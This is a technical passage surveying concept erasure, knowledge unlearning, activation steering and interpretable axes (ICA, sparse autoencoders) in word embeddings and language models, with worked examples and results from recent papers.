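The proof covers convex losses, such as the one in logistic regression, but not accuracy. Suppose that along some direction, every member of group A has the value 0, while three quarters of group B have the value −1 and the rest have 3. Both groups average 0, so logistic regression learns nothing from this direction. But a threshold at −0.5 classifies 87.5% of the items correctly if the groups are equally large. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) similarly points out that a linear score can still be informative for ranking when the groups have equal means. In the example above, a random member of A ranks above a random member of B 75% of the time.

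A category removed from a whole dataset can also remain readable in part of it. Ravfogel and colleagues note that gender may be unreadable across a set of biographies but readable among the nurses in that set. For example, women might average 1 unit higher than men among nurses and 1 unit lower among engineers. If the two professions are equally common and have the same gender mix, women and men have the same overall mean, so LEACE changes nothing.

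Finally, the means are exactly equal only in the data used to compute the edit. In the example of two round clouds with centres 4 standard deviations apart in 300 dimensions, we have to estimate the category direction from a sample. Projecting out that estimate leaves part of the true difference in place:

| Examples per group | Best possible linear accuracy on new data after removal |
|---|---|
| 100 | 85% |
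| 1,000 | 65% |
| 10,000 | 55% |

A perfect result on the original sample is therefore weak evidence that the category is gone.

### What nonlinear classifiers can still find

A linear edit that removes the difference between averages leaves differences in spread, such as that of the car words on dimension 133, and a nonlinear classifier can use those differences. After 35 rounds of INLP, linear classifiers could no longer recover gender, but a small neural network still recovered it with 85.0% accuracy.

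Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, described a method in October 2026 that targets any kind of dependence. An encoder e turns each vector x into a code of 512 numbers. A decoder d then tries to rebuild x from the code and the category's value c. Training minimizes

|x − d(e(x), c)|² + λ × HSIC(e(x), c)

HSIC measures dependence and, with suitable settings, is zero only if the code and the category are independent. The first term favors codes that keep everything needed to rebuild the vector. The decoder receives c separately, so the code can omit it, and the second term penalizes any remaining dependence between the code and c.

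Simai and colleagues proved that if the reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of the category, no classifier can recover the category from the code, and the code retains as much other information as possible. The proof does not guarantee that training will meet both conditions, and it assumes that the rest of the content is independent of the category.

The test used short biographies labelled with gender and one of 28 professions. In BERT's unmodified vectors, a nonlinear probe identified gender at least 99.4% of the time. After removal, it was right about 56% of the time, compared with 53.7% for always guessing the larger group. Accuracy for professions fell from about 81% to 74%. At a similar level of removal, the previous best method, Obliviator, reduced profession accuracy to 56%, or to 61% when it had access to the profession labels.

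Removal was less complete in Llama 3.2 1B, where gender accuracy was still about 63%. Three other kinds of classifier found little more gender information in the BERT codes, with accuracies of 54% to 57%.

A direct test of independence was more sensitive and showed that a weak trace remains, though detecting it takes thousands of examples. On two sets of tweets labelled by dialect, the test detected no dependence in any of 20 samples of 1,000 tweets. With 5,000 tweets per sample, it detected dependence in 13 of 20 samples from one set and 10 of 20 from the other.

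LEACE returns vectors that fit into the original space, but this encoder returns codes in a new one, so a system that uses the old vectors needs retraining. If a category overlaps with content we want to keep, no method can remove the category completely without losing some of that content. In one of the study's datasets, the topic of a prompt alone predicts whether it is toxic 71.4% of the time, so removing every trace of toxicity would also remove information about topics.

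### Removing knowledge from a language model

A language model can store the same information in several places, just as several units carried sentiment, so removing a category from one layer may leave it in others. *LEACE* therefore also describes a version that removes the category from every layer in turn.

Most methods for erasing a subject from a model's weights edit the layers that contain neurons. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, argued in June 2026 that these methods overlook the token embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up for each piece of text before the first layer. Their method, EMBER, starts with 300 sentences about a subject such as Harry Potter and 300 unrelated ones. It approximates the embeddings of all the tokens in these sentences as weighted sums of shared directions, and lets each direction apply to only 1% of the tokens. It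 then picks out the directions F that occur mainly in tokens specific to the subject, and subtracts them:

e′ = e − s × Σ yᵢzᵢ, summed over the directions in F

Here e is a token's embedding, zᵢ is a direction, yᵢ is its weight for that token, and s sets the strength. The edit changed at most 174 token embeddings per subject in Llama 3.1 8B, or 0.14% of the vocabulary.

Suslik and colleagues tested 18 subjects with four-option questions, where guessing gives 25% accuracy. EMBER alone lowered Llama's average accuracy from 84.4% to 45.8%. Adding random noise of a similar size to the same tokens lowered it only to 76.9%, so the direction of the edit matters.

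Replacing the same embeddings with the vocabulary's average lowered accuracy only to 69.6%. This is surprising if EMBER only removes information, because the average vector contains no information about any particular token. EMBER may lower accuracy further because it often works best with s above 1, which subtracts more than the estimated contribution and could push the model toward wrong answers.

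EMBER helped most in limiting how much knowledge the edited model regained when trained on a few paragraphs about the subject. Two existing methods, RMU and CRISP, had cut Llama's accuracy on the subject to 23% and 37%, but this training raised it to 70% and 76%. With EMBER added, it rose only to 47% and 52%. EMBER combined with a related edit of the neuron layers resisted this retraining best, with accuracy recovering only to 35%. The combination also lowered accuracy on similar subjects from 92% to 76%, although editing the neuron layers alone did slightly more damage.

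Side effects were most common for words that belong almost entirely to the subject. Gemma 2 2B could still describe Prince Harry after EMBER removed Harry Potter, but Llama, with Valentine's Day removed, got stuck repeating itself when asked for a romantic movie. EMBER edits only English tokens, so the same knowledge may remain accessible in other languages.

### Checks after removal

The first check is to train a new linear probe on edited vectors that were not used to compute the edit, then test it on a third set. The baseline for its accuracy is that of always guessing the most common group, which may be well above 50%. It also helps to measure how well the probe ranks items and to repeat the test within important subgroups, such as individual professions. If the probe can still identify the group, the edit probably used the wrong direction or too few examples.

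The next step is to train several nonlinear probes, such as a neural network with a few layers and a nearest-neighbour classifier. Each network should be trained from several random initial values and the highest accuracy reported, as Simai and colleagues did, because a single probe may fail only because it trained badly. For an edited language model, a short round of retraining on the removed subject is a similar check.

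The last check tests unrelated abilities. For word vectors, this could be a similarity benchmark and the nearest neighbours of random words. For a language model, it should include general questions, questions on closely related subjects and ordinary prompts that contain the edited words, because an average over general questions can hide damage to subjects close to the category. Removing the same number of random directions gives a baseline for the damage that any edit of that size would cause.

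## Steering a model toward a category

To steer a language model toward a category, we add the category's direction to the model's internal vectors while it generates text. For example, Wu and colleagues steered a neutral story toward the Eiffel Tower by adding a direction for Paris. This usually changes every coordinate slightly, but some methods change only a few dozen units.

### Building the vector

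The usual steering vector v, known as a difference of means, is the category direction computed from texts that express the category and texts that don't. During generation, we then replace the residual-stream vector h at a chosen layer with

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength.

In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built such vectors for 20 concepts, including humor and a habit of using nautical language. For each concept, a language model wrote five pairs of opposing instructions. The model to be steered then answered 100 questions under each instruction, giving 500 pairs of answers. The researchers averaged the model's vectors over the tokens of each answer, subtracted one average from the other within each pair, and averaged the 500 differences.

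Matched pairs are useful because v contains everything that differs on average between the two sets. If the positive texts are film reviews and the negative ones are restaurant reviews, steering toward positive sentiment will also steer toward films. For a language, the natural contrast is text in other languages. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026), which is mainly about differences between sparse-autoencoder features, builds its language vectors this way.

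If there are no matched counterexamples, we can subtract the average of the whole dataset from the category's average, a common shortcut that *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes. If the category makes up a share p of the dataset, the result is (1 − p) times the difference between the category's average and the average of the rest. It therefore points in the same direction as that difference but is shorter, and it still includes any difference in topic between the two groups.

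### Choosing the layer and the strength

The same α can steer one model weakly and another strongly because their vectors differ in length. It is better to express the strength as a fraction of the typical length of h at that layer, as Wu and colleagues did. They found that the effect grows with strength at first, then declines as the output gets worse.

Normalization may be part of the reason. If the added vector is perpendicular to h and c times as long, the total length grows by a factor of √(1 + c²). The next normalization step divides by that length, so the contribution from h shrinks to 89% of its former size for c = 0.5, 71% for c = 1 and 45% for c = 2.

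The best layer also varies between concepts, so a test that uses one layer for every concept can make a good vector look ineffective. Robertson and colleagues searched over all layers and nine strengths, with 50 trials per search.

### What else the addition changes

Suppose a later step reads the vector along some direction u of length 1. After steering, the reading is

u · h′ = u · h + α(u · v)

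Pushing an embedding along v changes its reading along u by the length of the push multiplied by the cosine between u and v. If the cosine is 0.3, a push of length 10 changes the reading by 3. In 4,096 dimensions, an unrelated direction typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with v, so the same push changes the reading along that direction by only about 0.16.

As with projection, steering toward one category affects another only if their directions overlap, and two directions can share coordinates without overlapping. We can therefore steer toward a diffuse category without disturbing every other category.

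This calculation is exact only for linear readings at the layer where we add the vector. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how steering changes the generated text. They steered three models toward about 50 behaviors each, such as thoroughness or conciseness, and had another model score the output on 67 behaviors. Steering toward one behavior significantly changed 22 to 33 others on average. The median change was 0.20 to 0.25 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with about 0.007 for random directions.

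The similarity between two steering vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in these side effects. It can't explain all of it, because similarity is symmetric and the effects often aren't. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of the pairs where both were significant.

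Ong and colleagues made better forecasts by estimating how a steering vector v changes between layers. They fitted a matrix W that predicts a later layer's vectors from an earlier layer's, and trained a probe r for each behavior at the later layer. The predicted side effect is r · (Wv). For the largest predicted effects, the sign was correct in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. The forecast needs only ordinary text from the unsteered model, so we can use it to decide which side effects to check, but it is still too inaccurate to replace checking them.

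### Keeping only some of the dimensions

Suppose we keep the entries of v in a set S of dimensions and set the rest to zero. Let q be the share of v's squared length in S. The shortened vector v_S satisfies

v_S · v = Σ vᵢ² (over S) = q|v|²

so it pushes along the original direction only q times as far. Dividing v_S by q restores the full push, but it also makes the vector 1/√q times as long as v. The extra length is sideways movement, which amounts to √((1 − q)/q) times the length of v.

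| Dimensions kept | q | Length after restoring the push | Sideways movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two that hold 80% of the squared length | 0.80 | 1.12 | 0.50 |
| Largest 20% of a random direction | 0.65 | 1.24 | 0.73 |
| Largest 10% of a random direction | 0.44 | 1.51 | 1.13 |
| A random 10% | 0.10 | 3.16 | 3.00 |

Steering toward a diffuse category with only a few dimensions therefore gives either a weaker push or more unwanted movement. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) uses q to decide how many dimensions to keep, and reports that keeping a similar number of small entries instead doesn't work.

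The table assumes that later layers read the category along v. If they read it along another direction r, the effect of v_S is the sum of rᵢvᵢ over S. The best dimensions to keep are those with the largest rᵢvᵢ, and even a large entry of v has no effect where r is zero. This may be why a vector in *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) kept most of its effect with only 9 of its 3,072 dimensions, chosen by their estimated effect on the output.

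### Distributed Sparse Interventions

Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, choose individual units from the whole model by their effect on the output. The units are coordinates of the attention heads' outputs, before the model projects them into the residual stream. The three models in the study have between 69,632 and 147,456 such units. The method, DSI, has four steps:

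1. Run the model on prompts that contain ten solved examples of a task and on prompts that contain none. Record the average difference in each unit's activity.
2. Use gradients to estimate how much adding that difference to each unit would raise the score of the correct answer. Start with the n units that have the highest estimates.
3. Adjust the choice of units and the strength of each one together, in up to 50 steps. Repeat from several slightly different starting points.
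4. Add the resulting amounts to the chosen units while the model answers a new question without examples.

Ernst and colleagues tested DSI on 12 tasks. In six of them, such as naming a country's capital, translating a word into French or labelling a review as positive or negative, the answer isn't in the prompt. In the other six, the model has to pick a word from the prompt, such as the one fruit in a list with two animals. They compared DSI with function vectors, an earlier method that averages the outputs of influential attention heads and adds the result to the residual stream. These are average accuracies on the first token of the answer, with the best layer for each function vector:

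| Model | Answer in the prompt? | No steering | Function vector | DSI, 64 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | No | 2% | 57% | 89% |
| Qwen 3 8B | No | 4% | 33% | 87% |
| Gemma 3 4B | No | 1% | Not tested | 86% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Yes | 28% | 63% | 98% |
| Qwen 3 8B | Yes | 3% | 43% | 98% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Yes | 12% | Not tested | 96% |

Sixty-four units are less than 0.1% of the total, and 4 to 32 were enough for many tasks. DSI often did as well as putting ten solved examples in the prompt.

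The comparison favors DSI because DSI tunes the strength of every unit on correct answers, while function vectors are plain averages. A dense vector tuned the same way would be a fairer baseline. The results also don't show that tasks align with the stored axes. No nonlinearity acts on the separate coordinates of a head's output, so showing alignment would require the random-rotation test described earlier.

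#### Why the best single units don't make the best set

The effect of changing two units can differ from the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a model makes two copies of a number x and multiplies them. If x is 3, adding 1 to x before the copying raises the output from 9 to 16, a gain of 7. Adding 2 to one copy raises it to 15, a gain of 6. Doing both gives 6 × 4 = 24, a gain of 15 instead of 13. Attention layers in transformers multiply internal values in a similar way, and nonlinearities cause interactions too.

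Ernst and colleagues looked at the 16 units with the highest estimated effects on translation in Llama 3.2. Some lowered the correct answer's score when changed alone, and paired units often needed different strengths. When the researchers skipped the third step and gave 64 top-ranked units one shared strength, Llama's accuracy fell from 89% to 66% on tasks without the answer in the prompt, and from 98% to 73% on tasks with it. Small sets of units also did much better when they could include units from several layers.

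#### Open-ended concepts

A harder test is to work a concept into ordinary answers. Ernst and colleagues used AxBench for this, a steering benchmark that describes each concept in a short phrase, such as "references to musical instruments or compositions". They tested 500 concepts on each of two Gemma 2 models. A language model gave every answer three scores from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero.

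On open-ended text, DSI matched recent dense methods when it could change as many units as the residual stream has dimensions (2,304 or 3,584), and it did about as well with 1,024. With 64 units, it only matched simpler dense baselines. Its large advantage on short tasks therefore doesn't carry over to open-ended text, where some of the competing methods tune their vectors.

The units DSI chose were also less specific than their small number suggests. Ernst and colleagues examined 150 concepts, all from the benchmark's text genre, that DSI had steered successfully in the larger model with 256 units each. Although the concepts ranged from grammar to emotions, 81 units appeared in more than 80% of the sets. On average, these shared units must make up at least a quarter of each set. They probably help the model express concepts in general.

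The sets did contain some information about the concepts, because related concepts tended to share more units. One cluster contained music, food, social gatherings and casinos. But before naming a set of units after a concept, we should compare it with the sets for unrelated concepts and remove the units they share.

### When one direction is enough

Steering with one fixed vector (rank-1 steering) works best when the example differences point in similar directions. Robertson and colleagues measure this agreement, A, as the average cosine between pairs of differences. With many examples, the average cosine between a single difference and the steering vector, which points in the mean direction, is √A. A typical example therefore has a cosine of 0.8 with the steering vector when A is 0.64, but only 0.3 when A is 0.09.

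Layers with high agreement were more likely to allow effective steering. When Robertson and colleagues searched only the 15 layers with the highest agreement, they needed an average of 8.2 trials instead of 13.7 to reach 95% of the best score they found. Final scores hardly changed on average, but they fell noticeably in 8 of 60 combinations of model and concept, by up to 10.8 points out of 100.

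They also computed the ratio of the agreement between differences from the same question to the agreement overall. A high ratio means that the direction depends on the question and that an average over questions is a compromise. The direction for humor varied a lot between questions, and the direction for moralizing varied less. Concepts with a higher ratio took more trials (correlation 0.37 or 0.44, depending on the measure) and reached lower best scores (correlation −0.46).

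Robertson and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is usually the amount of searching needed to find a good layer and strength, not the lack of a useful direction. Their evidence supports this for many concepts, but concepts with high ratios still scored below a plain instruction in the prompt after a long search, which suggests that using one direction does limit steering for those concepts. Their score also hides some failures because it averages a concept score and a coherence score. Fluent text with no trace of the concept gets about 50 out of 100, while the same text would get zero on AxBench.

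*Curveball Steering* (2026) gives further evidence that the best direction can depend on the input. It divided examples into clusters and found that each cluster's steering vector differed substantially from the overall one. Adding several directions in fixed proportions doesn't solve this problem, because their sum is another fixed direction. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) combines the main directions of the differences between its examples in this way, which may reduce noise but still adds the same vector to every input. To benefit from a subspace, we have to vary the amount of each direction with the input, as *MetaSteer* (2026) trains a network to do.

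### Affine steering

An affine map multiplies a vector by a matrix and adds a constant, so it can move different inputs by different amounts. MidSteer, a method from Gaintseva and colleagues, uses an affine map to replace a source concept with a target concept while changing the vectors as little as possible. It extends LEACE, which removes concepts.

Let a be the covariance between the vectors and a label for the source concept, and b the same for the target. Each is a multiple of that concept's category direction. For a single pair of concepts, the map is

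f(x) = x + β(b − a) × [aᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [aᵀΣ⁻¹a]

where μ and Σ have the same meaning as in LEACE and β is the strength. The fraction measures how strongly x expresses the source. An input that expresses it strongly moves a long way from source to target, and an input with a reading near zero hardly moves. If b is zero and β is 1, the formula is the same as LEACE.

The plain method compared with MidSteer reverses a vector's component along the steering direction, so it turns the source category into the target but also the target into the source. In an image generator, both methods turned horses into motorcycles about equally well. But when the prompt already asked for a motorcycle, the plain method lowered the images' motorcycle score from 70.7 to 52.9, while MidSteer left it at 70.7.

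They also tried to replace toxicity with helpfulness in Llama 2. At strength 3, plain steering barely changed toxicity, from 0.371 to 0.369. At strength 5, toxicity was slightly higher, and the score for unrelated concepts such as creativity and mathematics fell from 8.46 to 3.11 out of 10. MidSteer at strength 5 lowered toxicity to 0.281 and kept the unrelated score at 8.48. But helpfulness didn't rise, so in this test MidSteer worked more like removal than replacement.

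MidSteer needs more data than a difference of means does. Gaintseva and colleagues used 1,000 examples to estimate the covariance with each concept and 50,000 to estimate Σ. The resulting map can become part of the model's weights, so it doesn't slow the model down.

### Curved categories

Adding the same vector has a different effect at each point on a curve. Suppose the seven days lie evenly on a circle of radius 1, and we use the vector from Tuesday to Friday to represent "three days later". Adding it to Monday gives a point near Saturday, 1.32 from the centre, instead of Thursday. Rotating each day's point by 154 degrees around the centre, in the plane of the circle, would move every day forward by three.

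Even with the right endpoints, a straight path between two days leaves the circle. Its midpoint is 0.90 from the centre for neighbouring days but only 0.22 for days three apart. In the second case, the midpoint is almost equally far from all seven days, so a half-strength push may not clearly favor any of them.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared straight and curved paths in Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged the model's vectors for each answer to questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", fitted a smooth curve through the averages, and moved along it in 50 steps. They did the same for months, letters and ages. The model's answers passed through the values in order along the curve, but along a straight line they jumped between values that aren't neighbours, and words unrelated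 to the question sometimes became more likely than any of the values.

The researchers also measured how far the output probabilities were from those the model produces without steering. For weekdays, the distance was 0.93 along straight paths and 0.34 along curved ones. Across the four categories, it was about 2.8 times as large for straight paths as for curved ones.

The smooth changes probably depend on steering close to the output, because Gupta and colleagues got step-like changes when they steered along the weekday circle in an early layer. They found that moving halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of the hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. Following the curve is therefore a good way to move from one day to another, but it doesn't reach the times in between.

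### Choosing a method

A dense difference of means is the best starting point for most categories because it needs no training. The reasons to use something else depend on the target:

| Target | Example | Method to try |
|---|---|---|
| A topic, language or tone | Nautical terms, French, positive sentiment | Dense vector |
| A task with short answers that we can check | Naming capitals | A few tuned units |
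| A concept whose direction depends on the input | Humor | A subspace, with amounts that vary with the input |
| An ordered or repeating set | Letters, weekdays | A fitted curve in a subspace |
| One concept in place of another | Motorcycles for horses | Affine map |

We can choose between them in five steps:

1. Collect matched examples and divide them into three parts, for building the vector, choosing the settings and testing the result.
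2. Compute the agreement among the example differences at each layer, both within and across contexts.
3. Try the dense vector at the layers with the highest agreement, with at least five strengths from zero up to the point where the text breaks down.
4. If a small change to the model is important, search for a few units by their joint effect on the output. Compare them with random units and with the sets for other concepts.
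5. If examples agree within contexts but not across them, or if the category's averages form a curve, use a subspace.

When steered text loses fluency, the steering strength is usually too high. If the text becomes incoherent before the category appears as the strength increases, a lower strength won't help, and the layer or the direction is probably wrong. Repetition can raise a concept score, so fluency needs a separate score.

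We also need separate tests for whether steering changes unrelated concepts. When steering toward French, we can check that the answers still contain the same facts, and when steering toward positive sentiment, that a restaurant review is still about the restaurant. Better matched examples may be enough to fix a change in topic, but if inputs that already express the target get worse, an affine map is a better choice.

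An effect that appears at only one strength may be an accident of the search, since the best of 50 trials will look good partly by chance. To avoid relying on one strength, Ong and colleagues found the range that gave normal text and fitted a line to the scores at five strengths within it. If the effect grows steadily over such a range on new prompts, the vector is probably usable. Otherwise, we should check whether the best strength differs between inputs before looking for a new direction.

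## Changing the axes so that a category takes fewer dimensions

The number of dimensions a category takes depends on the axes, so we can look for axes that reduce that number. The mildest way is to rotate the finished vectors, and the most drastic is to train a new model with units that are easier to read. Milder changes keep more of the original vectors but can't concentrate as many categories into a few dimensions.

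| Change | What it preserves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | All distances and angles | Only perpendicular directions can have their own axes |
| Whitening, then rotation | All information, but not distances | Amplifies directions with little variance |
| Retraining word vectors with assigned dimensions | Most benchmark performance | Needs word lists and a new training run |
| Sparse autoencoder | An approximation of each vector | Heavy computation and thousands of items to interpret |
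| New model with sparse or readable units | None of the original vectors | Usually lower performance for its size |

### Rotation

We can give one category its own axis by scaling its category direction to length 1, making that the first axis, and choosing any perpendicular directions for the other axes. The category direction then has a participation ratio of 1. *Analytical Methods for Interpretable Ultradense Word Embeddings* (2019) uses only transformations of this kind, because other transformations distort the structure of the word space.

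Fitting several categories at once is harder because the axes must be perpendicular. Categories A and B from the four-dimensional example have directions (2, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1). The cosine between them is 0.5, so no rotation can give each category its own axis.

Zobnin proved another limit in *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*. Let W be a table with one word vector of length 1 in each row. The interpretability of axis k is

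interpₖ = Σ Wᵢₖ Wⱼₖ (wᵢ · wⱼ), summed over all pairs of words i and j

This score is high when similar words have similar values on the axis. For axis k, it equals the k-th diagonal entry of (WᵀW)². Rotation doesn't change the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, so it can only redistribute the total score among the axes. For example, if WᵀW has 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the two axes score 9 and 1. After a rotation by 45 degrees, they score 5 each.

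This limit applies only to Zobnin's measure. A rotation could still make many axes easier to read at once by some other measure, such as the sum of the fourth powers of the coordinates, which does change with rotation.

Zobnin chose to rotate to the principal components, which gives the first axes as much of the total as possible. Two fastText models trained separately on Russian Wikipedia shared many of the extreme words on their first rotated axes, far more than on their stored axes. Later components had nearly equal variances, so their axes were not stable. In published Russian models, the leading components included ones for function words, personal names and foreign words. These components are useful for a broad overview, but a narrow category may still be spread over many components.

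Another option is to look for sparse coordinates directly. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) describes a method by Park, Bak and Oh that uses factor analysis to rotate the embedding table so that each row or column has only a few large values.

### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for axes whose values are as independent of one another as possible. It has three steps:

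1. Subtract the average vector from every vector.
2. Whiten the vectors, so that every direction has a variance of 1 and no two coordinates are correlated.
3. Rotate the whitened vectors until the values on each axis are as far from a normal distribution as possible.

The third step works because mixtures of independent quantities tend toward a normal distribution. Suppose the vectors are built from independent features, each present in 5% of words. Such a feature has an excess kurtosis of about 15, where a normal distribution has 0. If all the features have the same variance, an axis that mixes them with weights w, scaled to length 1, has an excess kurtosis of

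15 × Σ wᵢ⁴ = 15 / PR(w)

An axis that follows one feature has a kurtosis of 15, an equal mixture of four features has 3.75, and an equal mixture of 100 has 0.15. In this example, the axis with the highest kurtosis also has the lowest participation ratio over the features. ICA programs often use a measure that is less sensitive to extreme values than kurtosis.

Principal component analysis uses only variances and correlations, so it can't make this distinction. After whitening, all directions have the same variance, so it can't choose one rotation over another. ICA chooses a rotation using the shape of the distributions. ICA fails if the vectors are normally distributed, and it can't find more axes than there are dimensions.

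Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, applied independent component analysis (ICA) to 300-dimensional word2vec vectors. One axis had high values for "cars" and another for "italian", and "ferrari" was high on both. They ran an automatic version of the word intrusion test, which gives a higher score when an axis's top words are closer to one another than to an intruder word. ICA axes scored 1.57, compared with 1.26 for varimax, a standard sparse rotation, and 1.13 for principal components.

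#### Do the axes match across languages?

Yamagiwa and colleagues ran ICA separately on fastText vectors for seven languages and used translations to match the resulting axes. Several of the matched axes had the same theme in every language, such as first names, ships and the sea, plants, or meals.

In a translation test using the matched ICA axes, an English word's nearest neighbour in another language was the correct translation 19% of the time, averaged over five languages. The figure was 1% with principal components and 85% with a map fitted to known translations. These results suggest that the languages share only part of the structure, although Yamagiwa and colleagues describe the axes as nearly universal.

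Li, Matsuda and Yanaka (2024), in *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA*, used a stricter test. ICA starts from random values, so they ran it ten times per language and grouped similar axes. Of 300 groups, 118 were highly reproducible in English, 104 in Chinese and 64 in Japanese. They then tested 118 axes from each language for statistical dependence across languages and found 47 matches, 26 of them across all three languages. The matches included themes of religion, war and mathematics.

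Five people who knew all three languages judged whether the matched axes were similar. Their agreement with one another was only fair, with a kappa of 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Li and colleagues misread this as fair agreement between the axes and human judgment. The best-supported conclusion is that a few dozen themes recur across languages.

#### ICA on current models

Standard ICA programs often fail on language models because a few vectors are extremely long. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) scaled every vector to length 1 before running ICA. With a million vectors per layer from GPT-2 Small, ICA then converged in 8 of the 12 layers, compared with 2 without the scaling. The count rises to 10 if it includes layers where at least 95% of the axes converged.

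ICA can also concentrate a diffuse difference in text embeddings on a few axes. Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance*, fitted 32 ICA axes to the embeddings of texts and their translations. In multilingual-e5-large-instruct, the difference between English and French peaked on a few axes. It had no such peak in EmbeddingGemma, which scored lower on matching translations. With many more axes, ICA showed no peak or failed to converge.

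### Assigning a category to each dimension

ICA decides which themes get an axis. To choose the categories ourselves, we can change how the vectors are trained. Şenel and colleagues did this for GloVe in *Imparting Interpretability to Word Embeddings while Preserving Semantic Structure*. They took 300 groups of words from Roget's Thesaurus and assigned one to each of the 300 dimensions. For each pair of words i and j, the new loss adds this term to GloVe's squared error:

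k (Gᵢ + G′ⱼ)

Gᵢ is the sum of g(wᵢₗ) over every dimension l whose group contains word i, where wᵢₗ is the word's value on that dimension. G′ⱼ is the same sum for word j's neighbour vector. The function g is ½e⁻²ˣ for x below 0.5 and 1/(4ex) above that. It falls as x rises, so training raises a word's value on its group's dimension, but this effect weakens as the value grows. The weight k was 0.1.

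Only 16,242 of the 287,847 words in the vocabulary belonged to a group, but related words outside the groups also had high values on the groups' dimensions. "Guerrilla" and "insurgency" had high values on the warfare dimension, although neither was on its list. "Integers", "polynomial" and "theorem" had high values on the dimension for abstract numbers.

These are the main results for the original and modified vectors:

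| Measure | GloVe | Modified GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Intruders that people found | 28% | 71% |
| Agreement with human similarity ratings (correlation) | 0.552 | 0.579 |
| Semantic analogies | 78.9% | 80.0% |
| Grammatical analogies | 64.1% | 63.5% |

The dimensions therefore became much easier to interpret, with almost no loss of performance on these tests. Accuracy at classifying the sentiment of film reviews also rose to about 78%, but the size of the gain is unclear because the paper reports GloVe's accuracy as 72.6% in one comparison and 77.3% in another.

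Some dimensions picked up unintended meanings. The word list for taste included "polish", which in lowercase text can also mean the nationality, so "warsaw" and "kraków" ranked near the top of that dimension.

Changing the training worked much better than converting finished vectors. Şenel and colleagues also converted finished GloVe vectors, using each vector's dot products with the average vectors of the groups as its new coordinates. The converted vectors scored about as high on automatic interpretability, but their accuracy on semantic analogies fell to 12%. The group averages aren't perpendicular, so the conversion distorts the distances between words.

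The added term rewards high values on the assigned dimension but doesn't penalize information about the category in other dimensions. Zeroing the warfare dimension may therefore leave the category readable from the others. This happened with gender in the version of GloVe that was supposed to keep it in the last coordinate.

### Sparse autoencoders

Rotations and ICA provide at most one axis per dimension. A sparse autoencoder replaces them with a much longer list of directions, but uses only a few for each vector. It computes a strength for every item on the list and then rebuilds the vector x:

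a = ReLU(Ex + b)
x′ = Da + c

Each row of E reads one item's strength, and each column of D is that item's direction. The standard loss is

|x − x′|² + λ Σ |aᵢ|

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second penalizes active items. A common variant, Top-K, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths.

In the four-dimensional example, the list can include both (1, 0, 0, 0) and ½ (1, 1, 1, 1), although they aren't perpendicular. A shift of (1, 1, 1, 1) then needs one item with a strength of 2, for a penalty of 2λ. On the stored axes it would need four items with a strength of 1 each, for a penalty of 4λ. So categories A and B can each take a single item, which no rotation allows.

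The main drawback of autoencoders is the compute needed to train them. According to Liu and Han, the public Gemma Scope collection took more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3. They found ICA competitive with public autoencoders when a probe could use only a few components, so they recommend trying ICA before training an autoencoder.

#### Splitting and absorption

A category can also be spread over many items on the list. In feature splitting, a longer list replaces one broad item with several narrow ones, such as pets, livestock and fish instead of animals. In feature absorption, a specific item is active in place of a general one for some members of the general item's category.

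The penalty encourages absorption. Suppose "starts with s" and "starts with st" have perpendicular directions of length 1. Representing "stone" with both items gives a penalty of λ(1 + 1) = 2λ. A single item that points halfway between the two directions needs a strength of √2, so its penalty is only 1.41λ. The autoencoder can therefore reduce the penalty by leaving the "s" item off for "stone", but someone who uses that item to find words that start with "s" will then miss "stone".

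In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared the inputs that activate an item with the members of a human category. They studied 36 autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, using first letters as the categories. For each letter, they took the most specific item that was active for at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter. The item roughly matched the letter in only 5% of cases. The item for "b" was also active for "getBean" and "listBox", so it seems to represent a "b" somewhere near the start.

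In one autoencoder, the "s" item did not activate for 682 tokens that start with "s", and 306 of those tokens activated an item for the fragment "st". The "st" item also activated for "estanding", so it isn't simply a subcategory of "s". Zhang and colleagues found that nearly all absorbing items partly overlapped with the general item in this way.

They also tested how many items it takes to identify a category, using ten image classes and five levels of star rating for reviews. With ReLU autoencoders, 13 of the 15 categories were easiest to identify from several items together. When they included Top-K autoencoders, a single Top-K item gave the best result for 12 of the 15. The number of items needed therefore depends on the autoencoder as well as the category.

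This test required all the chosen items to be active at once, which suits a category whose members must meet several conditions together. It would miss a category split into separate items for pets, livestock and fish, because few inputs activate all three. A probe that adds up the items would handle that case better.

#### Comparison with plain probes

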